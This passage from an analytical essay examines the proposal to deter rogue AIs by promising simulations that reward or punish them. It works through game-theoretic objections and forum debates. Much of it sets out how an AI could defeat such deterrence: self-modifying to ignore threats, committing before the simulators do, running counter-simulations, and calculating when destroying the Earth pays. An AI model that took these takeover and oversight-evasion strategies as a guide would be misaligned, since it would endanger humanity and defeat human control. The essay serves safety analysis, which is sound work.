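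The conclusion does follow, and there is a formal result close to it. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn what it is going to do. They prove that if simulating costs less than nothing, because somebody subsidizes it, the simulator always does it, and the simulated player becomes what economists call a Stackelberg leader, who commits to an action and leaves the other to adapt. Free simulation can have the same result, but it also allows equilibria in which the simulator doesn't always look. (An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither player would gain by changing theirs alone.)

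In one of their examples, the simulator is worse off for being able to simulate. The simulator chooses the row and gets the first payoff in each cell:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always does better with Left, getting 3 rather than 2 if the simulator plays Up and 1 rather than 0 if it plays Down. The simulator knows this and plays Down, so it gets 2 and the other player gets 1. If the simulator can see the other player's choice before moving, the other player can choose Right, confident that the simulator will respond with Up. The other player then gets 2 and the simulator gets 1. Nelson's simulators are in much the same position if they decide whether to punish the copy based on what they see in it.

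However, the theorem doesn't support the objection's third premise, because the proof assumes that premise. Kovařík and colleagues stipulate that a simulator who has learned the other player's action always makes the best response to it and never carries out a threat at a loss. They acknowledge that this limits how widely their results apply. Simulators who had resolved to punish whatever they found would violate the assumption.

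Their games also differ from Nelson's plan in that the simulation is a rehearsal for a later encounter. In their main example, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI is honest, she and the company earn $25,000 each; if not, the company takes her savings and all the profit. She can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox first. In one equilibrium she does so five times out of six and otherwise trusts the AI without testing it, and the company cheats 7% of the time. Her savings are at stake only after the simulation. Nelson's simulators have no later encounter to prepare for, because the copy is the only AI they can reward or punish.

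Kovařík and colleagues define the value of simulating as how much more a player can expect to gain if she knows the other's action before choosing. In the game with the AI, that value is zero, because relenting is never worse for the simulators than punishing, whatever they learn. Simulators who have not bound themselves therefore have no reason to run the copy, and the AI wins without having to modify itself.

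### Whether the AI can change before it looks

The AI in Nelson's own model can't make the modification. In the coin-toss story from his 2007 blog posts, the builders keep the AI in a box while it reads a copy of all their stored knowledge, and they ignore its output for many cycles. By the time it can affect anything, it has read about the simulations. Nelson also modelled it on AIXI, which has a fixed method of choosing and doesn't rewrite itself. The 2010 objection is about a different kind of AI, one that gains control over its own design early enough. Whether real AIs will gain that control early enough depends partly on how people train them.

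Even an AI with such a moment may not be able to use it as the objection describes. The commenter says the AI has an incentive to stop understanding these threats. To notice this incentive, it must already have thought of people who might simulate it, and it must expect them to back down when they find that it cannot be threatened. An AI that expected them to punish it anyway would have no such incentive. The AI that notices the incentive hasn't learned anything about any actual simulators, so it is still first in the order of learning. But it binds itself because of what it thinks they would do, so it isn't clearly first in logical order.

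The AI could avoid this by binding itself for reasons that have nothing to do with simulators. It might conclude, much as Parfit did for people who cannot deceive each other, that ignoring threats is a good policy in general, and adopt it without asking who is likely to threaten it. Kokotajlo similarly describes an agent as wanting to commit before it thinks about what others will do, so that its decision does not depend on theirs and theirs may come to depend on its own. The premise is therefore more plausible for a broad commitment than for one aimed at simulators. However, the AI must then choose without considering the case in which the commitment would hurt it most.

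### Whether the copy makes the same change

The claim that a faithful copy reproduces the original's self-modification looks almost trivial. If the original would rewrite itself in its first minute, a copy given the same inputs would too.

Simulators might try to get round this by starting the copy after its first minute in an unbound state, or by deleting the modification. They could produce an AI that listens to threats this way, but it would be the wrong AI to threaten. The original in a failed world knows, or can check, that it has bound itself. It shares its situation only with copies that have done the same, so it has no reason to care what happens to an unbound copy. An inaccurate copy that fails to make the change by accident is equally useless, because Nelson's threat depends on a faithful copy as much as the objection does.

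Chance is a more serious complication. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes a simulation that reveals exactly what a player will do from one that reveals only the probabilities. Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock, paper, scissors against Alice, and the robot picks its move at random, with equal probability for each. If Alice's simulation reproduces the robot's random choices, she wins every game. If it gives her only the probabilities, she learns nothing useful. But suppose Bob instead picks at random among three robots that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. Alice then learns the move from either kind of simulation, because the random choice was made before the robot she simulates existed.

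A young AI could likewise let some unpredictable physical event decide whether it binds itself. A copy started from before the event might then be unbound when the original was bound, or the reverse. Simulators would learn how often AIs of this kind bind themselves, but not what any particular original did. That weakens the premise but hardly helps the simulators. They can still examine the copy after the event, and if it has bound itself, punishing it gains them no more than if the decision had not been random.

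### Blindfolds

A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that a commitment is useless unless the other side sees it. In Chicken, a driver can wear a blindfold so that she can't see whether her opponent has thrown out his steering wheel. If both drivers wear one, neither has any reason to throw out the wheel. The commenter suggested that adding a laser scanner that beeps if the other car has swerved would be even better. If both drivers have a blindfold and a scanner, they are back in ordinary Chicken, except that neither gains by giving up the ability to steer.

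Kokotajlo wasn't persuaded, because he thought that a driver with a blindfold and a scanner loses to a driver with only a blindfold, who cannot react to anything. If each driver wrongly expects the other to keep some means of reacting, both may choose the plain blindfold and crash. The commenter answered that a blindfolded driver lacks information but can still swerve, and that going without the scanner helps her only if her opponent knows she has none.

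The commenter thought the objection was stronger for agents who never meet and can only simulate or reason about each other, since either could end all communication by declining to simulate the other. Kokotajlo replied that refusing to simulate another agent doesn't stop it from simulating you. He saw the refusal as a kind of commitment, in which the agent resolves to act on what it already believes and hopes that others will notice and adapt.

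He seems to be right about this for the AI in Nelson's story, which modifies itself so that it can't understand threats and does so where the simulators can see it. A broken radio can have the same effect. In a standard example, two people have parachuted into unknown mountains and want to meet, but each would prefer the other to do the walking. If one has a radio that can transmit but not receive, she can announce her location and say that she will wait there, and the other walks to her because he can't argue with her.

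The simulators can also choose not to see whether the AI has made a commitment. They could leave the whole process to a machine that checks only whether the humans in the simulation survived and never looks for a commitment in the copy's code. The AI cannot observe this machine, so it has to work out that simulators would build one.

### When the AI knows the simulators only in outline

Simulators can run the AI, stop it, inspect it and run it again. The AI has to rely on whatever people wrote before 2040 and its own reasoning about what a successful civilization would be like. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post said that the better-informed side has the advantage. In this view, the race depends on knowledge rather than time, because an agent that predicts well can choose better commitments and lose less flexibility by making them.

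Kokotajlo disagreed that more knowledge means more power. In his example, he knows nothing and commits to a plan that favours him, with war as the alternative. You know a great deal, including what he will commit to. If you care only about future consequences, this knowledge leads you to go along with his plan. By this reasoning, openness to inspection is an asset for the young AI. It cannot bluff, but it also never has to persuade the simulators that its commitment is genuine. Yudkowsky, who was also in the discussion, took it as a warning sign when an argument implies that the computationally weaker agent wins.

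The simulators do gain something from their better view, because they can run the copy with different beliefs about their policy and see which beliefs, if any, make it yield. If it yields when it thinks they are bound to punish, they know which commitment would have worked, and if it ignores them in every run, they know that none would. The AI can defeat this investigation with a simple policy of ignoring all threats, since the copy then behaves the same way in every run.

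The simulators' own commitments are harder to convey. Nelson insisted that the aligned AI must be transparent to the rogue AI, so that the rogue AI can predict the consequences of its actions if it is the copy, though he thought this might be hard to arrange. The rogue AI in his model assumes that it will get zero reward forever in any scenario it cannot compute. If it couldn't compute what the aligned AI would do next, it would expect zero reward as a copy whatever it did, and so would act as if it were the original. Nelson noted that this depends on an arbitrary design choice. If rewards ran from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1, the same agent would seek out scenarios it couldn't compute. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, he adds that some agents of this type cannot act sensibly once they know of a computer as powerful as themselves, and simulators would have many such computers.

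An AI that handles uncertainty better needs to know much less about the simulators. In the game above, an AI that is sure it is the copy yields once it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the simulators are bound. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that it is the copy, the threshold rises to 20%. It can make such an estimate from a rough idea of the simulators, much as a tenant can predict what a bank will do about unpaid debts without knowing anybody who works there.

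But the simulators gain by binding themselves only if the AI's estimate would have been different otherwise. Suppose an AI that is sure of being the copy would put the chance at 15% if they were bound and at 5% if they weren't. It yields at 15% and ignores them at 5%, so the commitment gains them 10. If it would say 15% either way, it yields anyway and the commitment gains them nothing. If it would say 5% either way, it ignores them, and the commitment only obliges them to punish it, which loses them 1. An AI's guess about simulators in general, formed from its own assumptions about civilizations, may well not depend on whether these simulators are bound.

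The simulators come first in logical order only if the AI's reasoning tracks their actual decision, at least roughly. Soares and Fallenstein point out that one decision can depend on another even when prediction is imperfect, and give the example of programmers who can predict their AI's choice with 90% accuracy. A young AI can't follow everything a superintelligence thinks, but it only needs to work out whether the simulators would still punish a copy that had made itself ignore threats.

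## The reply: simulators who punish whatever the AI has decided

An AI gains nothing by making itself ignore threats if the simulators would still punish a copy that ignores them. A commenter made this reply when the objection of May 2010 came up again later that year. The reply depends on the simulators being unconditional punishers, who punish every AI that harms humans, including those they know could not be deterred. An AI that foresees this may decide not to change itself.

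### The 2010 inequality

The same discussion produced a short calculation for Nelson's rogue AI, which wants only to finish its calculation C. It uses three probabilities, all of them the AI's own estimates:

- Pb is its chance of finishing C if it turns the Earth into computing hardware.
- Pg is its chance of finishing C if it spares the Earth.
- Pn is the chance that it is the original and not a copy in a simulation.

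Pb is a little higher than Pg because once an AI has taken the planet apart, nobody can switch it off, by accident or on purpose.

Suppose the AI modifies itself so that it can't understand threats from simulators. If it is the original, it destroys the Earth and succeeds with probability Pb. If it is a copy, the simulators punish it and it has no chance at all. Its overall chance is Pb × Pn. If it leaves itself unmodified, it understands the threat and spares the Earth, and its chance is Pg whether it is the original or a copy. Modifying itself therefore pays only if

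Pb × Pn > Pg.

If Pb is 0.99 and Pg is 0.95, Pn must exceed 0.95/0.99, or about 96%. An AI that thinks there is even a 5% chance it is a copy should therefore not modify itself.

This is the same threshold as in Nelson's 2007 example, although his AI was choosing between a ruthless takeover and a friendly one, not whether to modify itself. The two choices are equivalent here because unconditional punishers treat an AI that can't hear the threat exactly like one that heard it and attacked anyway. An AI willing to take the risk can therefore attack without modifying itself, since the modification was useful only for influencing the simulators and would not change what these simulators do.

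### When only some simulators are unconditional

The 2010 calculation assumes that every simulator punishes. The extension to a mixture of simulators is this report's own. Let r now be the chance that the AI's simulators, if it has any, punish it whatever it has decided. Suppose that all the others leave an AI alone once they see that it has made itself ignore threats.

A modified AI then has its usual chance Pb unless it is a copy in the hands of unconditional punishers, which has probability (1 − Pn) × r. Its overall chance of success is Pb × (1 − (1 − Pn) × r). This is more than Pg only if

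(1 − Pn) × r < 1 − Pg/Pb.

With the same figures, the right-hand side is about 4%.

| Chance of being the original (Pn) | Modifying pays only if r is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4.1% |
| 50% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 40% |
| 96% or more | No limit: it pays even if all simulators punish |

So the reply doesn't require most simulators to be unconditional. An AI that thinks it has a 50% chance of being a copy, and that one simulator in ten would punish it whatever it has decided, should not modify itself. But r must be above 4% even if the AI is sure it is a copy, so simulators can't make up for a lower r by running more copies.

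The relevant share is the fraction of copies that unconditional punishers run, which can be much larger than their fraction of civilizations. Suppose that one successful civilization in a hundred is an unconditional punisher and runs ten times as many copies as each of the others. That civilization runs 10 of every 109 copies, or about 9%, which is enough when Pn is one half. The imbalance could be larger, because simulators who would relent have little reason to run copies. If they stopped running them, r would rise, but so would Pn, and the AI cares only about the combined chance that it is a copy and that somebody will punish it.

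### What the calculation assumes

Both versions assume that a copy which spares humanity can continue its calculation, and that the worst a copy can suffer is failure. If the AI minded the punishment as much as it wanted to finish C, the limit on r at even odds would fall from 8% to 4%. Such a punishment would have to be worse for the copy than being switched off, and most people who have proposed these schemes refuse to inflict one.

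The most doubtful assumption is that Pn does not depend on the AI's policy. The commenter who did the calculation argued that the AI can't revise Pn, because a perfect simulation and the real world give it the same evidence. This means nothing the AI observes can change Pn, but the AI's own choice still might. If simulators can tell from an AI's design that it would make itself ignore threats, they may decide copying it is a waste of time. An AI that modifies itself then has reason to think it is the original.

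Suppose Pn would be 0.5 for an AI that listens to threats and 0.97 for one that modifies itself. Modifying gives at least 0.99 × 0.97, or about 96%, against 95% for sparing the Earth. The AI should then modify itself even if every simulator who runs copies punishes them unconditionally. To prevent this, the simulators must commit to building copies of AIs they already know they can't deter, just to punish them. This is a stranger commitment than resolving not to let a copy go unpunished. Nelson's promise comes close, since he said he would copy whichever rogue AI the other future would have produced.

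Other commenters in 2010 questioned whether Pn could be low enough. One pointed out that an AI might want to calculate any of a huge number of things, such as large Mersenne primes, the digits of pi, or a constant that matters only to one mathematician's research. Nobody could simulate an AI for each of them, so any particular AI should think it unlikely that anyone had copied it. Another commenter answered that the simulators need only simulate enough AIs drawn at random from roughly the range people might have built.

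This answer is correct, because the rarity of a particular goal affects originals and copies equally. Suppose there are a million equally likely goals, people solve alignment in half of all possible histories, and each time they succeed they run two AIs drawn at random. For any given goal, there are then two copies for every original. Pn is therefore one third, and would be the same with a billion goals. With this Pn, modifying is worthwhile only if r is below about 6%.

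Counting copies this way treats each as equally likely to be the one deciding. Elga defends such a rule only for individuals within a single possible world, and *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) disputes his derivation even for that case. An AI that rejected the rule would need another way to estimate Pn. But the 2010 inequality holds for any Pn up to 96%, so the AI would have to be nearly certain of being the original for it not to apply.

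One 2010 commenter thought that a rapidly improving AI could become nearly certain that it isn't in a simulation, either by looking for flaws in its surroundings or by working out that detailed simulations would take too much computation in its universe. Another commenter replied that a simulation can be less detailed than reality, because nobody who has lived only in a simulation knows how much detail to expect. Matolcsi adds that a young AI can't know what kinds of computation are possible outside its world, where even the laws of physics may differ.

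An AI might also dismiss the whole subject. The commenter behind the inequality concluded that people shouldn't build an AI that doesn't believe the simulation argument. Matolcsi guesses that an AI that dismisses hypothetical simulators would also be unable to manage the complicated plot needed to take over the world. But he admits that some people are very shrewd in politics and would never take such an argument seriously.

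### The same argument from the AI's side

Once the simulators see that a copy has made itself ignore threats, they gain nothing by punishing it. If they wait until then to decide, they won't punish it, and r is zero. They are unconditional punishers only if they commit to punishing before they look and then keep that commitment, which people might not do.

The AI can make the same argument about its own policy. The simulators hope that the AI will leave itself unmodified if it expects punishment whatever it has decided. The AI can hope that they won't bother to punish it if they expect it to ignore them whatever they have decided. Like the simulators, it must commit to its policy before finding out the other side's, because once it knows that it faces unconditional punishers, it does better by giving in.

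With Pn at one half and the same figures as before, either side can turn out to be right:

- Suppose that every simulator is an unconditional punisher. An AI that modifies itself has about a 50% chance of success, and one that doesn't has 95%. It leaves itself unmodified and spares humanity, so the simulators never have to punish anyone and have no reason to change their policy.
- Suppose that every AI modifies itself come what may. Simulators who punish regardless then pay for punishments that change nothing, so they do better to relent. That makes r zero, and the AI's chance is 99% instead of 95%, so it has no reason to change its policy either.

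The inequality is correct in both cases. It gives the AI's best choice for a given r, but the two sides are competing over what r will be. Even exact values of Pb, Pg and Pn can't determine which side commits first.

The calculation is set up in the simulators' favour. An AI that first estimates r and then decides whether to modify itself is adapting to their commitment, so it has already let them go first. It is a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, and it gives in to agents that have already committed. The objection of May 2010 assumes the opposite, that the simulators look at the AI and then decide. An AI that had bound itself before thinking about r would never make the comparison.

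Having only a rough idea of the other side doesn't help either. Suppose the AI puts r at 5%, below its limit of 8%, and modifies itself. The simulators think that half of all young AIs will ignore them whatever the simulators do. With the payoffs in the previous section's table, binding themselves is worthwhile as long as that share is below 10/11, so they become unconditional punishers. The result is a standoff, even though neither side miscalculated.

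### Counter-simulations

An AI that has taken over the world can run simulations too. It could make many copies of its younger self and let those that ignored the humans' threat finish whatever they wanted to do. A young AI that expected this would think itself less likely to be in a simulation run by humans. Matolcsi raises the possibility himself for AIs that want only to survive, and says he doesn't know how to reason about it. He still hopes that such an AI would at least leave people alive, since it would give up little by doing so and would improve its chances if the simulators are human.

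A commenter on his post argued that the AI would win this contest because it can devote far more resources to it. Suppose humans had only a 1% chance of prevailing over the AI and would run 1,000 copies if they did. Weighted by that chance, those count as 10 copies. An AI that prevails the other 99% of the time needs to run only 999 copies to make its younger self 99% sure that it is not in a human simulation. If the humans' chance were one in a thousand, about 98 copies would be enough. The less likely humans were to succeed, the fewer copies the AI needs to cancel out their simulations.

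The number of counter-simulations the AI needs also depends on what it does with them. Suppose that all human simulators of Nelson's AI are unconditional punishers. If the counter-simulations let every copy finish C, the AI has to bring its chance of being in a human simulation below 4%. It then needs about 24 originals and counter-simulated copies for each copy that humans simulate, again weighted by how likely each side was to win. But if it switches off the copies that spare humanity, matching the humans one for one is enough, because sparing the Earth is then exactly as dangerous as destroying it, and destroying it otherwise has the higher chance of success.

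This is the brain race that troubled Elga, except for when the copies are made. Dr. Evil installs his extra brains before the message arrives, so a referee objected that if he remembers making them, he can't be one of them. Elga replied that the memory is good evidence of what Dr. Evil did, but not that the person remembering it is Dr. Evil. The young AI has no such memory because it hasn't made any copies yet, and it has to predict that it will make them after it has won.

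A victorious AI that simulates its younger self spends resources on influencing a decision it has already made, just as people would in 2050. It will do so only if it bound itself earlier or is updateless. The counter-simulation objection therefore doesn't avoid the commitment problem, because it requires the AI to make and keep a second commitment, of the same kind that the humans' punishments depend on.

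Matolcsi replies that running simulations takes relatively few resources. To win over its younger self, the AI would also have to offer it more than humanity does, and he expects this to be hard. Many people would give up much more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that values every planet equally would not give up more for the Earth than it is worth as material.

There is another reason to think he is right about AIs that want as many paperclips as possible. If the victorious AI gives ten planets to a copy with the same goal, the copy covers them in paperclips, which the victor would have done anyway. Ten planets from humans would otherwise have had no paperclips on them. The young AI therefore gains from the human offer but not from its own, however many copies it expects to make. But this reply works only for payments. An AI that wants to finish C gets everything it wants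 from whoever lets it finish, so humans can't offer it more than a counter-simulation that does the same. Punishment is therefore more vulnerable to counter-simulations than payment is.

A commenter asked why a paperclip maximizer wouldn't also simulate young AIs and reward those that adopted its goal. Matolcsi answered that humans are unusual because they badly want to protect something in the failed worlds. A paperclip maximizer has no special attachment to anything there, so he doubts that many would try to trade for the Earth in particular. He concedes that if a young AI could think of too many possible simulators with different wishes, it might ignore them all and do as it pleased.

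### Acting as if in base reality

The original AI may control everything within reach, while a simulated copy controls very little. A commenter on a later version of Nelson's idea concluded that a paperclip maximizer should therefore act as if it were in base reality, even if it is probably in a simulation, because its decisions matter far more there. Matolcsi, discussing the same argument for humans, calls it the exact inverse of Pascal's wager: God almost certainly exists, but so much more is at stake if he doesn't that one should act as though he didn't. He doesn't quite accept the argument, because the simulators' universe may be vastly bigger than the one they simulate, so a tiny slice of it could be worth more than everything in view.

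The argument also overstates what the AI stands to lose. An AI in base reality that spares the Earth still gets nearly all of the universe. It loses one planet, plus three galaxies for each year of any delay, according to a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that Matolcsi cites. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be a copy or not, simulators who can offer more than it would lose can still persuade it to spare the Earth.

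Simulators who only punish are in a much weaker position. A copy that cares about real paperclips loses none when they switch it off, so the threat is no reason to surrender even one planet. The copy may even accept the punishment gladly. One commenter in 2010 responded to threats against simulated people with "Bring on the torture!" A copy of this commenter would know that the original was refusing too, and would willingly suffer for the sake of what happened in the real world.

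Another commenter suggested a less extreme version, in which an agent counts what happens in a simulation at, say, a thousandth of its value in reality. With that discount in the 2010 calculation, the AI spares the Earth only if it thinks it is more than 42 times as likely to be a copy as the original, even if every simulator punishes. Without the discount, odds of about 1 to 24 that it was a copy were enough.

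The objection is weaker if each additional planet matters less to the AI than the last. The commenter who wanted the paperclip maximizer to act as if it were in base reality made an exception for this case. Such an AI might prefer a good chance of some paperclips in every universe to a small chance of a great many, and would agree to spare people where it wins in return for a few paperclips where they win. This gives the AI a reason to trade with humans, but it doesn't make punishment inside a simulation any more effective.

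### Goals that a simulation cannot satisfy

Some AIs would have nothing to lose in a simulation because they could not get what they want there anyway. A 2010 commenter gave the example of a paperclip maximizer that doesn't count simulated paperclips.

In the inequality, the copy's chance of success is zero whatever it does. Sparing the Earth is then worth Pn × Pg and destroying it Pn × Pb, which is always more. So the AI attacks at every value of r, and even if it sees only a one-in-a-million chance that it is the original. Another commenter accepted this and said the scheme works only on AIs with limited goals, such as finishing a calculation.

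Even Nelson's choice of goal may not be safe. One participant in the 2010 discussion defended it by pointing out that real hardware would be calculating C even if the AI's surroundings were simulated. Another replied that computing C must ultimately mean something physical, such as storing the answer in a particular medium. An AI that understood its goal this way might not care about an answer stored on someone else's hardware in a different course of events. Nelson can stipulate that his AI wants C completed, but people who build a rogue AI by accident can't choose how it understands its goal.

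Simulators can influence many of these AIs by offering them rewards outside the simulation, as Matolcsi does with his ten planets. He worries more about AIs whose goals are objectionable, or which have plans for the particular people around them. The simulators could not let such an AI carry out its plans on simulated people who can suffer, and the AI might lose interest if the people were actors or unconscious puppets. He would promise to negotiate a substitute with any such AI that first committed to leaving people alone. For example, an AI that loved fox-hunting might get thirty planets instead of ten, on condition that it hunted only robot foxes that feel nothing.

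He concedes that some AIs would not accept any substitute that people could tolerate. Such an AI would expect to get nothing it wanted in a simulation even if it cooperated, so it would destroy the Earth. Simulators committed to unconditional punishment would still have to punish its copies, even though no threat or offer could have changed what the original did.

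## Whether either side can bind itself in time

An unconditional punisher in 2050 has to carry out a promise that somebody made decades earlier, even though the danger has passed and nobody can enforce the promise. A driver in Chicken can commit herself by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, but people alive today have no comparable way to bind themselves. They can only publish what they intend to do, and they or their descendants can later do something else.

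The AI may be able to rewrite itself one day, but by then it may already know about the simulators.

### Making the promise easy to keep

Nelson's Open Promise limits what people may have to spend or do, and it exempts each person from anything they consider blatantly unethical, even if everyone else approves.

These limits make the promise easier to keep but also easier to get out of. Someone who decides in 2050 that creating a mind just to test it is cruel would have no obligation under the promise. A rogue AI therefore has to predict people's future ethics as well as their honesty.

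By 2012 Nelson also doubted that a promise would change anything. In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)*, he calls it a "credibility gap" when people's endorsement now has no effect on what they do later. He groups this with the opposite case, where the aligned AI would run the simulations whether or not anyone had promised it.

The same list gives several reasons people might back out. The simulation might take too many resources, or break later rules about creating intelligent beings. The rogue AI might escape from it and cause a catastrophe for the whole civilization. Or nobody might bother, even if the simulation took few resources. The risk of escape could matter a lot to people who are otherwise safe. If they put it at one in a million, and an escape would destroy everything they have, the expected loss is already a tenth of the hundred-thousandth of their resources that the Open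 Promise allows them to use.

### What a later self owes an earlier one

In 2024, Matolcsi pledged to put a lot of his own resources into the simulations and the payments if he lived to see a good future. He encouraged others to do the same, and hoped that even a small number of people who lived through the arrival of superintelligence could cover the costs.

One commenter advised him to commit only to thinking carefully about the argument after the singularity (the arrival of superintelligent AI and the upheaval that follows). He should then carry out the scheme if it still seemed good. The commenter thought deals with parties one can never meet were potentially very dangerous, and saw no reason to make stronger commitments than necessary.

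Matolcsi explained why he wanted a stronger commitment. He is now afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves, so giving up a tiny part of the universe to prevent this seems obviously worthwhile. A million years after a successful singularity, his friends will be alive, the fear will be gone, and spending ten planets on a strange simulation may look like a waste. He worried that if he promised only to think carefully, his future self would conclude that he was a total utilitarian, who cares about the sum of wellbeing and would rather fill the ten planets with happy people. As a compromise, he proposed going ahead if no serious new downsides had appeared and the costs and benefits were still roughly what they had seemed in 2024.

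Wei Dai, who first proposed the updateless approach to decisions, objected that people can't commit to the scheme even if they want to, because nothing they do today would bind them after the singularity. The argument is much weaker if nobody knows what people will decide then. He compared such a commitment to one agent yelling at another to do something the other doesn't want to do. If a child vowed to spend all his future money on comic books and action figures, the adult he became would just ignore the vow.

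Matolcsi conceded that the commitment could not be binding, but he changed the example so that the child solemnly promises to spend one hundred-millionth of his fortune on action figures. He thought a rich adult would usually keep this promise, which would cost a billionaire ten dollars. Another commenter had known a few adults who made such commitments to themselves, but agreed that most people would not follow through.

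Dai answered that the adult might pay because he is unsure whether he owes his former self something, and people after the singularity probably won't share that doubt. Dai also argued that money matters less to people the more of it they have, partly because they run out of good ways to spend it. A future utilitarian who wants to fill the universe with good lives doesn't run out, since the last planet is as useful to him as the first, so giving up a hundred-millionth of everything would be a serious loss.

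The second answer is strong, but it also applies to people who would have refused in 2024. If alignment has an even chance of succeeding, the scheme gives up ten planets in one future to save one in the other, so a total utilitarian loses on average, whether he decides before or after he knows the outcome. Matolcsi himself says it is a bad deal for such a person. A person's future self could break the promise either because he has learned that he is safe or because his values have changed. Becoming updateless would help only with the first.

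Soares had made a related objection, that the survivors could provide the resources but would choose to use them for other things. He guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi replied that many people already think saving the Earth is worth a few planets, and that they could provide those planets without any help from the utilitarians. The scheme would then fail only if no such people remained, or if the others did not let them act on their values.

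### Binding people by handing over control

Nelson came across the same difficulty in a 2007 draft, on the same blog as *Adam Elga on deterrence*. He imagined an AI that can't give itself a reward above 0.5 per time step, but can make a simulated copy of itself that gets 1. It plans to let the copy relive its own experience for the first half of the period it cares about, then give the copy a reward of 1 per time step for the second half. If it thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the copy, it can expect an average of 0.75 per time step in the second half instead of 0.5.

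Halfway through, however, the original discovers that it isn't the copy, loses interest and abandons the project. The AI can see this coming at the start, so it never begins. Nelson suggested several ways round this:

- The AI could hand control of the world to a new AI that mostly does what it wants but insists on maintaining the copy.
- It could seal the copy in a self-sufficient pod, deep underground or in outer space, where its later self is unlikely to dismantle it for parts.
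- It could run the copy ahead of itself, so that the copy gets its reward before the original loses interest.

Nelson later marked the draft as out of date because he had misunderstood how AIXI works, but the problem of following through doesn't depend on AIXI. People face it too, and they can't use most of his remedies. They cannot set planets aside or run a superintelligence's simulations until they have a superintelligence. But they could hand over control by building the promise into the aligned AI. Alice does this in Nelson's coin-toss story, so her AI, rather than Alice, has to follow through. The builders would also decide before they knew whether alignment had worked, while they still had Matolcsi's reasons for wanting the promise kept.

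Dai would probably oppose this. When asked why he expected his future self to stick to the updateless approach, he said that he no longer fully endorsed it, although he knew of no better one. If he follows it in the future, it will be because he thinks it right at the time, not because he committed to it earlier. He was even more opposed to building it into AIs. They would keep using it until they decided to stop, and if the theory is consistent in the relevant sense, they would never decide to stop. The surest way for future simulators to bind themselves early therefore takes the decision away from people who might have learned better by then.

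### Paying and punishing

A pledge to punish is harder to keep than a pledge to pay, but the usual explanation, that the survivors gain nothing by punishing a copy, is incomplete. They gain nothing by paying one either, and Matolcsi's worry about his future self concerns a payment. Paying also requires them to give up ten planets, whereas switching off a copy saves electricity.

Survivors have more reason to keep a promise of reward than a threat of punishment. A copy that spared its humans did what the survivors wanted, so they owe it something. If they fail to punish a copy that attacked, they break their word but wrong nobody. The exemptions in the Open Promise also favour rewards, because a society is much more likely to forbid hurting simulated minds than giving planets away. A few enthusiasts could provide rewards from their own resources against the majority's wishes, but the majority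 might well stop them from punishing anyone. These obstacles to punishment are worst for the unconditional punisher, who has to punish copies that no threat could have deterred.

An uncertain AI may still comply. A commenter called avturchin replied to Dai that a young AI won't know whether people will keep the promise either, so it would put the chance at 0.5 and accept the deal. Suppose people run one copy if they keep the promise, and let q be the chance that they solve alignment. If the AI spares humans, it loses one planet with probability 1 − q and gains ten with probability 0.5 × q, so it should accept if q is above 1/6. If it put the chance of people keeping the promise at only 10%, q would have to be above 1/2.

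The figure of 0.5 has little support, but the AI doesn't need an exact one. This defence makes the pledge less important, since the AI is responding to its general expectations about people. Another commenter, Ryan Greenblatt, thought that no commitment was needed except under fairly narrow assumptions. Matolcsi gives the pledge a more modest role, as evidence. He hopes that the AI will find his post, which has Dai's objection underneath, and learn that some people really do want to carry out the proposal. That would suggest that similar civilizations do too. He says this is his main reason for writing the post.

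### The AI's window of ignorance

The AI can bind itself before learning of simulators only if it can already modify itself reliably. An AI built like today's language models may never have that chance, because it learns from an enormous amount of public text before it can do anything else, and that text is likely to include Nelson's promise, Matolcsi's post or some discussion of them. Nelson's rogue AI had also absorbed the Internet before it had to make any decisions.

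But an AI may have read about the deterrence argument without thinking it through. Nelson remarked in 2007 that nobody had ever changed how they live after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation. He admitted that neither he nor his readers would accept the deterrence argument if someone used it on them. An AI could be just as unmoved when it first gains control over its own design, and could then bind itself to ignore threats without working out who might be making them. It would also know only of a proposal, not a commitment, because it would have read that some people would like to run the simulations and that others doubt anyone will.

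An AI might also end up ignoring simulators without ever binding itself. *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* updates a 2007 list that includes three such AIs. The makers of the first are sure that their world is real and program this into it as an axiom. The second evolves through a process that favours acting as though the world were not a simulation. The third destroys the world before it considers the question, though Nelson adds that this could still be a partial win if it later changed its mind and recreated a world for people to live in. He calls such AIs irrational because AIs in their situation would on average achieve more of their goals if they took the possibility of a simulation seriously. This is true if the simulators run the same copies whether or not the AI can be influenced. If they don't copy AIs that cannot be influenced, an AI with the axiom loses nothing by having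 it.

### Whether the AI can trust its own modification

To bind itself, even an AI that hadn't met the idea would need to know how to change itself. A commitment is worthless if the AI's next version drops it or if the AI reinterprets it as it gets smarter. To prevent this, the AI has to make sure that a more capable mind keeps a particular goal, which is much the same problem that its makers failed to solve when they built it. An AI that is just capable enough to take over the world may not have solved it either. It can examine and copy itself, which helps, but it could easily believe that it had bound itself when it hadn't.

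Before the simulators in Matolcsi's scheme reward an AI, they ask their own superintelligence to check that the AI has really ensured that neither it nor its successors will ever harm the humans on Earth. An AI that meant well but failed to ensure this would not pass the check.

The motives of present systems may be unstable in a simpler way. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) warns that one running instance of a model could take up an ambitious goal and pass it to others through shared memory or context. It cites a period when Grok, the chatbot on X, often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" after the habit had spread this way. If an AI consists of many instances that influence each other like this, a commitment one of them makes may not last.

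Unreliable self-modification doesn't clearly favour the simulators. An AI that can't bind itself to ignore threats can't bind itself to spare humans either, and Matolcsi wants the commitment to spare humans to last at least a billion years. The commitment to ignore threats has to last only until the AI has taken over and dealt with the humans, which might take days, so a clumsy modification could be enough.

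### Binding itself before it checks

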